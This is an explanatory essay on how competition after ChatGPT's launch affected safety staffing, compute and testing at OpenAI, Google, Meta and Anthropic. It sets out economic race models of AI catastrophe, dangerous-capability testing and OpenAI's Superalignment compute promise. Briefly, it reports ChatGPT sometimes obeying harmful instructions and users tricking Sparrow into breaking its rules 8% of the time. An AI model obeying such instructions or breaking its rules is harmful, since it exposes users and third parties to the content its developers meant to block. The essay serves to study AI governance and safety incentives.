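# How AI companies' safety work changed after ChatGPT's launch, and what this shows about competition

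## ChatGPT's launch and the rivalry that followed

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, released to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers questions and writes prose or computer code in conversation, using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. Within weeks it had tens of millions of users, and within a year Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all released competing chatbots or models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI had warned since 2018 that a race between such companies could leave too little time for safety precautions, and ChatGPT's launch set off something close to such a race.

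### The companies in November 2022

Google researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, and Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in 2021. The public could use LaMDA only through AI Test Kitchen, an app that Google opened to small groups of Android users in the United States in August 2022. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described the app's guided demos, in which users could name a place and imagine exploring it, give a goal and receive a list of subtasks, or hold a conversation that stayed on the subject of dogs. When Google invited more people to register that October, it wrote that it felt "a great responsibility to get this right" (Google, 2022).

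This caution matched Google's stated policy. In its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised to build and test its systems for safety, to try them out in constrained environments "in appropriate cases" and to monitor them after deployment. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company would not yet let people produce text and images in bulk without controls, because doing so would not be responsible (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*). Google also had a commercial motive. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and a chatbot that answers a question outright gives people less reason to click on an advertisement.

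DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google's parent company Alphabet owned and ran separately from Google's own researchers, had a chatbot called Sparrow. It could search Google for evidence, and it had to follow rules such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), Sparrow gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time when asked factual questions. Participants who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for DeepMind's original dialogue model. DeepMind called Sparrow a proof of concept and did not release it. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who led the work, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that this was because the system still had many biases and other flaws.

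Meta, the owner of Facebook, took the opposite course. On 5 August 2022 it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States and shared the code and training data with researchers. The research team argued in its announcement that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation, so chatbots need to learn from people outside the laboratory. The chatbot soon produced offensive replies. A few days after the announcement, Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental research group, said in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that the replies were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust conversational AI. By then, users had flagged 0.11% of the rated replies as inappropriate. BlenderBot 3 had been public for almost four months when ChatGPT appeared, and it had not set off a race.

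Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had no public product. It had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's fullest early statement of its aims, appeared that March, after the rivalry had begun. Anthropic argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so a company that wants to do useful safety research must build models near the frontier. It conceded that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also warned that rapid progress might trigger races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust.

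OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way. In its 2018 charter, it said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that rival. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capability because advocacy alone would not give it any influence. A company that believes both things will compete hard until a safety-conscious rival is close to building AGI.

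Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filings, after including it in every earlier filing. The change is less stark than it sounds, because the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter didn't contain the word either, and the charter's safety commitments were in separate clauses.

Before any race began, the companies disagreed about whether releasing a flawed chatbot was a safety risk or a way to make chatbots safer. DeepMind held Sparrow back because of its flaws, while Meta released BlenderBot so that public use would reveal its flaws. A company's release of a chatbot after November 2022 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the company cared less about safety than before.

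### The launch and its reception

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. It then adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and DeepMind had used a version of it for Sparrow.

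OpenAI presented ChatGPT modestly, as a free "research preview". The launch post warned that it sometimes gave wrong or nonsensical answers and sometimes obeyed harmful instructions, and that its content filter would sometimes block safe content and miss unsafe content. OpenAI offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports of problems. It described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and applying what it learns from each to the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

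ChatGPT reached one million users in about five days, according to Fortune (2023). ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reported 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January, a level that took TikTok about nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years. The 100 million figure is an estimate by the investment bank UBS, not a count from OpenAI. UBS based it on outside measurements of web traffic, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double the December level, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The growth would be exceptional even if the estimate had a large error.

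OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had not expected ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, which summarised reporting by Bloomberg. The underlying model had existed for most of 2022, and at least two other laboratories already had comparable chatbots. The launch therefore mainly changed what companies believed about demand. They now believed that people wanted to talk to these systems despite their faults, and that the first company to offer a good one could take a large market.

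### Google's "code red"

By 22 December 2022, The New York Times had reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The report, by Grant and Metz, drew on an internal memo and audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had disrupted the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams in research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse and harmful content) and elsewhere to help build and release new AI products until a conference planned for May. It also moved to speed up its product reviews.

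Other outlets relayed more details from the same report. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* said that Google might limit early prototypes to 500,000 users and warn them that the software could produce false or offensive statements. It also reported one executive's remark that smaller companies had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) added that prototypes might ship with lower trust and safety standards.

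In late January CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) quoted a memo that prioritized a response to ChatGPT over the LaMDA team's other projects in the short term. Employees were already testing an internal chatbot called Apprentice Bard. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, had told staff at a recent meeting that wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so Google was moving more conservatively. Google was also cutting costs, and laid off 12,000 people that month, 6% of its workforce. Some weeks later Bloomberg's sources said that Google wanted generative AI, which produces text or images, in every major product with more than a billion users within months. According to The Decoder, Google replied that it had mainly encouraged employees to test its products internally, and that most staff were spending no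 extra time on AI.

Google's reassignment of Trust and Safety staff is good evidence that competition changed the company's priorities within a month. The reports do not establish that it shifted work from safety to products or reduced the amount of safety work, because they omit the number of people reassigned and their new duties. Those who joined a chatbot team could have been writing marketing plans or looking for harmful answers. SiliconANGLE interpreted the move as a precaution motivated by Google's fear of spreading false or toxic material.

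### Rival products and reorganisations in 2023

In January 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI extended their partnership. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) put the deal at $10 billion and reported that Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its Office software and Bing search engine. Other launches and reorganisations followed within weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Company | Event |
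|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google | Announces Bard, a public chatbot that runs on LaMDA |
| 7 February | Microsoft | Opens a preview of a Bing chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model |
| 24 February | Meta | Releases LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers |
| 27 February | Meta | Announces a new product group for generative AI |
| 14 March | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model; Anthropic opens access to Claude on the same day |
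| 21 March | Google | Opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |
| 20 April | Google | Announces the merger of its Google Brain research team with DeepMind, as Google DeepMind |
| 10 May | Google | Extends Bard to about 180 countries and territories |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Releases Claude 2, with a public website |
| 18 July | Meta | Releases Llama 2, free for most commercial uses |
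| 6 December | Google | Announces Gemini, the first major model family from Google DeepMind |

Google went from Ghahramani's refusal to a public chatbot in less than five months. The April merger affected safety work less visibly. DeepMind had been a research laboratory somewhat separate from Google's products, and its researchers now shared responsibility for the models those products would use. The merger also makes it hard to compare DeepMind's staff before and after, because the organisation around them changed.

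In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo of his own, according to Fortune (2025). As of October 2026, the same companies are still competing for users, researchers and capital.

### Safety investment, its level and its share

Safety investment here means the staff, computing power, testing time and research that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models. Each of the four leaves some trace that outsiders can try to measure:

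- People: the number of employees whose main work is safety, including alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.
- Computing power: the processor time that safety teams receive, or their portion of the company's chips.
- Testing time: above all the testing window, the time evaluators have with a model before the company releases it.
- Research: the safety studies a company carries out, of which outsiders see only the published ones.

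A company can increase one of these while cutting another. For example, it might hire more safety researchers but give them a week with a new model instead of the months they used to get.

Each quantity also has a level, the absolute amount, and a share, that amount as a fraction of the company's total effort. The two can move in opposite directions. If a hypothetical company grew from 300 employees to 3,000 and doubled its safety staff from 20 to 40, the share of employees working on safety would fall from 6.7% to 1.3%. Its executives could truthfully say they had doubled the safety staff, and a departing employee could truthfully complain that safety's share of the company had fallen to a fifth of what it was.

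Whether the level or the share of safety effort matters more depends on the work. Once somebody has written a good test for whether a model can help a user build a weapon, the company can run it on later models with little extra work. A small team can therefore serve a much larger company, and the level is the better guide. Reviewing every new product takes labour roughly in proportion to the number of products, so the share is more informative for that work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from early 2023, proposed that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. That ratio measures results rather than inputs and is arguably what one would most like to know, but there is no agreed unit for either kind of progress.

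People also disagree about what counts as safety work. OpenAI said RLHF substantially reduced ChatGPT's harmful and untruthful answers, and the same technique made the chatbot pleasant enough to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said that it was. If it is, a company racing to improve its chatbot may invest more in safety simply because it wants customers. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers has no customers today, so a company under pressure could let that research shrink while its total safety spending rises.

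Stronger competition since November 2022 may have lowered companies' investment in safety, raised it, or changed the kind of safety work they fund. In the same year, a single company could invest more in safety, devote a smaller share of its resources to it, and shift towards safety work that helps sell its product.

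## What economic models predict

In economic theory, competition can lead companies to do either more or less safety work. The direction depends mostly on what a company loses when a rival gets ahead and on who pays when an AI system does harm. The best-known model of an AI race leaves out customers and assumes that every precaution causes delay, so competition can only reduce safety. In models that include customers, courts and regulators, companies have reasons to spend more on safety, at least on the kinds that buyers notice.

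### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but a more skilled team can take more of them without falling behind.

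The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, and every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could be the profit that a rival's success would take away.

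The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely makes up for a lack of skill if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, a mediocre team can easily beat a good one by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Every team then faces the same choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team wants to change as long as the others keep to it. If all n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

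1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whatever the best rival's capability, the team's own is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance that it would have fallen short by less than ε is ε/μ.
2. Turning a loss into a win is worth se. A win is worth s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.
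3. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Cutting pays as long as se/μ is greater than 1/n, which means as long as s is above μ/(en). Below that level, a team does better by adding precautions. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, cutting doesn't pay even from complete safety. The equilibrium is therefore

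s = the smaller of 1 and μ/(en),

which agrees with the paper's formula. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, then with two teams μ/(en) is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and both choose complete safety. With four teams, μ/(en) is 1/(0.5 × 4) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Four teams with an enmity of 0.25 would therefore choose complete safety. Competition does no damage until en exceeds μ, so the same increase in rivalry could be harmless in one industry and dangerous in another.

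### What the teams know about each other

The equilibrium changes when teams learn how capable they are. If a team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. This brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, and stronger teams reduce their safety too.

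If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader must take enough risk that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to pass it. Its safety level is the margin divided by e, again capped at 1. With e = 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a margin of 0.5 allows complete safety.

For μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

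| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues called surprising. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own and 42% when they know everyone's.

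Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Which parameters ChatGPT moved

Of the factors in the model, ChatGPT's launch plausibly raised enmity the most, because a popular rival chatbot directly threatened Google's advertising revenue. The launch also increased the number of teams by turning companies that had not released their chatbots into competitors. Google's merger of Google Brain with DeepMind reduced that number, and Armstrong and colleagues had recommended merging groups as the most helpful way to do so.

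Companies also learned more about each other after the launch, because anyone could now compare their chatbots side by side, whereas each company previously had to guess how its own compared with rivals' unreleased ones. This change moved them from the top row of the table above towards the bottom row, where the risk is higher.

The launch probably did not change μ, which depends on the technology. But it suggested that μ was low, because OpenAI pulled ahead of laboratories with comparable chatbots by releasing its own.

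Most of these changes point towards less safety. But the model assumes a single finish line, while the companies have released one AI model after another, with chances to catch up each time. It also assumes that a careless product hurts its maker only if it causes a disaster, but a company that sells chatbots to banks or schools can lose customers over much smaller failures.

### Customers, courts and regulators

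In most industries, companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers pay more for them, courts make companies compensate people they injure, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked whether these incentives would be strong enough to make AI companies build safe products. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they expected the incentives to be weaker in AI than in other industries.

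Customers can only avoid an unsafe product if they can recognise one. Few can judge the safety of a complex AI system, and even its developer may be unable to. Courts can only take what a company owns, so a company has too little reason to worry about a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Some harms fall on people who never bought the product, or spread so widely that nobody can trace them to one company. Askell and colleagues gave the loss of trust in online information as an example. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and AI companies can move to another country to avoid those rules.

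Competition then adds a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The companies might all prefer that everyone test carefully, but a company that expects its rivals to rush has a reason to rush too. If they all rush, they finish in roughly the same order as before, with more dangerous products. In the extreme, companies could cut safety so far that even the winner gains little.

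A price war has the same structure but benefits the public, whereas competition on safety leaves outsiders bearing part of the harm. Drug companies also profit from being first, and Askell and colleagues asked why they don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers had already raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. If that is right, the effect of ChatGPT's launch on safety depends on both how fierce the rivalry became and how fast these pressures grew after 2022.

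The argument also depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there might not be one. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. A race without an end can also become less intense if one company gets far ahead, because the leader then gains less by trading safety for speed.

Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other and when they would gain a lot from all being careful or lose a lot from all being careless. They are also more likely to do so if a company would lose little by being careful alone and gain little by being careless while the others are careful. ChatGPT's success plausibly increased what a company loses by being careful alone and what it gains by releasing first. It may also have increased the harm companies share from carelessness, since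 a scandal at one could bring regulation on all of them.

### Where the industry starts

Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U, and they found this pattern in British firms' patents. When competition is mild, a little more of it drives evenly matched firms to innovate to get ahead of their rivals. When it is already fierce, a firm that has fallen behind expects little profit from catching up, so it innovates less. The effect of more competition therefore depends on how much there already is. The theory applies to safety only when customers value safety as part of the product. Few companies offered the public a chatbot in November 2022, which suggests that the industry was on the rising side of the curve. More competition should then have brought more of the safety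 features that customers want, until competition became too fierce.

Less competition also has drawbacks. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to concentrate, because training a model costs a lot and each additional use costs very little. A dominant company would have less reason to rush and might take more account of the risks it creates, but customers couldn't easily punish it by leaving. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggested that governments may need to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, including by setting safety standards.

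### Developers and the businesses that use their models

Much of the AI people use comes from businesses that build products on a developer's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer and several such businesses, for example travel agencies that answer customers through a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

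The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The developer's data helps every agency, though less per example than data an agency collects for its own needs. Only the agencies pay for accidents.

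An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Its rivals' losses don't matter to it, but they reduce the industry's total profit. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, the agency wants about 1.5 times as much data as would be best for industry profit.

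In this model, stronger competition lowers each agency's safety investment. When the number of agencies rises from two to five, each becomes less profitable and wants about 17% less safety data. The amount that would maximise industry profit falls by about 38%, so each agency's excess over that amount grows from 15% to 53%.

The developer may invest too little in safety training, because all the agencies benefit from it but the developer captures only part of that value in bargaining. It invests more as the number of agencies grows, because more of them pay for the same work. Making the developer share the agencies' existing liability would not help, since it would recover the money through higher fees.

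Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which more training data can reduce. It covers rivalry between developers only in a brief sketch, which suggests that competition lowers their fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. The model is more useful for predicting which kind of safety work developers fund, since businesses that pay for language models want reliable everyday answers.

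### Labs racing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on catastrophic risk. The model covers a hypothetical "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant fraction of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Faster capability research gives a lab a better chance at a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

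Three labs deciding together would accept another month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is equivalent to their loss from delayed profit. A lab deciding alone would also lose some of its chance at the prize, raising its loss to the equivalent of 2.75 points. Because slowing down wouldn't change the other labs' risk, it would count only a third of the reduction that all three could achieve together. It would therefore accept the delay only if the joint reduction were at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 points, which is 33 times the group's threshold.

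These numbers come from a calibration, the choice of inputs that turns the equations into figures, and Gan calls them illustrative. Several are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research and set the prize's sensitivity to speed so that they would choose to. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The paper is therefore no evidence that real labs race this hard, because the pace of the race is one of its inputs. Its contribution is to show what that pace would imply:

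| Situation with three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs decide separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap narrows if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the calibration fails because labs would exceed the assumed pace even without a prize for speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model needs a higher figure because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

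Adding labs makes the outcome worse, though the reason depends on how risk grows with the number of labs. In the main version of the model, the industry's total risk at a given pace stays the same regardless of the number of labs. With more labs, each one takes account of a smaller share of that risk and has more rivals to take the prize from, so it races harder. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four labs put in 95% and face an 81% chance.

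It may be more realistic to assume that each lab creates a fixed amount of risk at a given pace, so that a new lab adds risk. Each lab's incentive to race then peaks at three labs and declines as more join, because its share of a fixed prize shrinks relative to the business it could lose in a catastrophe. A fourth lab can therefore lead each lab to devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research. Total risk still rises unless this slowdown offsets the risk the new lab adds. If the labs don't slow down, going from three to four multiplies cumulative hazard by 4/3, so each lab would have to become 25% less hazardous to keep the total constant. If each became only 10% less hazardous, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. Gan found that total risk rose with every lab added, from one to five, but this is a numerical result for one calibration, not a general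 proof.

The model fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so it cannot predict whether competition reduces that share. Gan tested what happens if every lab has to raise it from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. It falls to 4% if a common rule also limits the labs' speed. A company could therefore devote much more computing power to safety while competition cancelled part of the benefit.

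One careful lab also achieves little by itself. If one of the three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three slowed down.

Gan's model and an older one by Armstrong and colleagues give different results for openness because the labs share different things. In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately stop racing, because their rivals can use each discovery right away and no lab can get ahead. In the older model, labs know how capable their rivals are, which increases the danger because a company that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. ChatGPT's launch gave competitors a product to compare with their own, but not the means to copy it.

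### Predictions for safety work

Competition can also make safety tests less reliable. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled tests that look for the most dangerous thing an AI system can do. Because these tests can miss abilities, they tend to underestimate the danger or detect it late. If test sensitivity is constant, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a danger threshold is exp(−rd), where r is the sensitivity and d is how far the system is past the threshold. With r = 2 and d = 0.5, the chance of a miss is 37%. If a shorter testing window halved the sensitivity, the chance would rise to 61%. Bova and colleagues named competition between developers as one cause of weak testing, because testing was voluntary and a company in a hurry had little reason to adopt demanding methods.

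None of these theories includes a variable for the number of safety staff or the length of a testing window. The predictions below are inferred from the closest quantity in each theory, and most don't distinguish the amount of safety work from its share of a company's total effort.

| Theory | Staff | Testing time | Research | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fewer on safety once rivalry passes a threshold | Shorter, especially when rivals are close | Less of any safety research that slows development | No prediction, but revealing capabilities usually raises risk |
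| Askell and colleagues | Fewer, unless customers, courts or regulators reward safety | Shorter if being first pays | Less on harms to outsiders | Little, unless buyers or regulators demand it |
| Aghion and colleagues | More on safety features that customers value, then fewer if competition becomes fierce | No prediction | The same rise and fall | No prediction |
| Tsoy | More at businesses that use AI than is best for industry profit; possibly too few at developers | No prediction | Directed at everyday errors; no prediction for catastrophic risk | No prediction |
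| Gan | No prediction, since safety's portion is fixed | Shorter, because the whole development period shrinks | More capability research, which offsets part of any added safety research | No prediction, but full publication of capability findings would end the race |
| Bova and colleagues | No prediction | Weaker tests that detect dangers later | Too little investment in better tests | No prediction |

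## Staff and computing power assigned to safety

After ChatGPT's launch, safety staffing changed in different ways at the four companies. OpenAI created a prominent safety team in 2023, gave it much less computing power than its members expected, and dissolved it within a year. Google DeepMind's main team for long-term risks nearly doubled in under two years. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, and Anthropic hired one of the two leaders of OpenAI's dissolved team. The companies rarely publish staff numbers, so most of the figures cover small specialist teams. These figures show the level of one kind of safety work better than they show how much of a whole company is devoted to safety.

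### OpenAI's 20% promise

On 5 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. Their plan depended on computing power at least as much as on staff. They would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test whether it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its research.

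In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, and "to date" seems to limit the base to what OpenAI had obtained or reserved by July 2023. OpenAI did not specify there how much would arrive in any one year. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained this to the team. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

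The South China Morning Post paraphrased the promise as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". On that reading, the 20% could also apply to chips on order for later years, which would bring the promise closer to a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would own.

The gap between these readings widens quickly when a company is growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles that amount every year. The table shows how many units safety would receive, with safety's share of the company's total in brackets.

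| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original amount, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| A fifth of the original amount in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.8%) | 20 (1.3%) |
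| A fifth of everything the company has | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise would give safety work 15 times as much computing power as the least generous. Even if safety work received a fifth of the company's original computing power every year, its share would fall to 2.5% by the fourth year, because that amount would stay fixed while the company's total grew. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while devoting a rapidly falling share of its computing power to safety.

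OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not strictly to the Superalignment team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" on that problem and expected many other teams to contribute. In principle, OpenAI could have counted the processor time those teams spent on alignment toward its promise. It did not make that argument to Kahn, whose requests for comment it did not answer.

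### What the Superalignment team received

Six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's budget quarterly, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to these sources, executives routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests even though its total use was far below the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published an experiment in December 2023, but one source said the shortage limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

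Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported their account under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The New Yorker later reported that the team actually received 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. The team would have received about that much in its first year if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the total in the fourth, which would end in mid-2027. In that case, OpenAI was not yet behind schedule when it dissolved the team. But OpenAI would have had every reason to tell the team about such a schedule, and Kahn's source said nobody did. The evidence that the team was short of computing power is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke a precise promise.

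The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never resumed work at the company. Kahn's sources said the team thereby lost its only member with enough influence to secure computing power. Another source said the team had struggled to get processors from the beginning.

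This disagreement affects what the shortage shows about competition. OpenAI can't use a safety team's chips to answer ChatGPT users or train its next model, and ChatGPT's success made both of those uses more valuable. If the shortage dates from the team's first months, commercial demand is a natural explanation. If it began or became severe only after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, the team's loss of its protector explains at least part of it. Both explanations could be true, because a team needs a powerful advocate most when other teams have profitable uses for the same chips.

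### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 other members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. They amounted to about 3% of the roughly 770 people who worked at OpenAI the previous November. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work in isolation.

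Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models under development much more than theorising about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI was therefore shifting towards safety work that was closer to its products.

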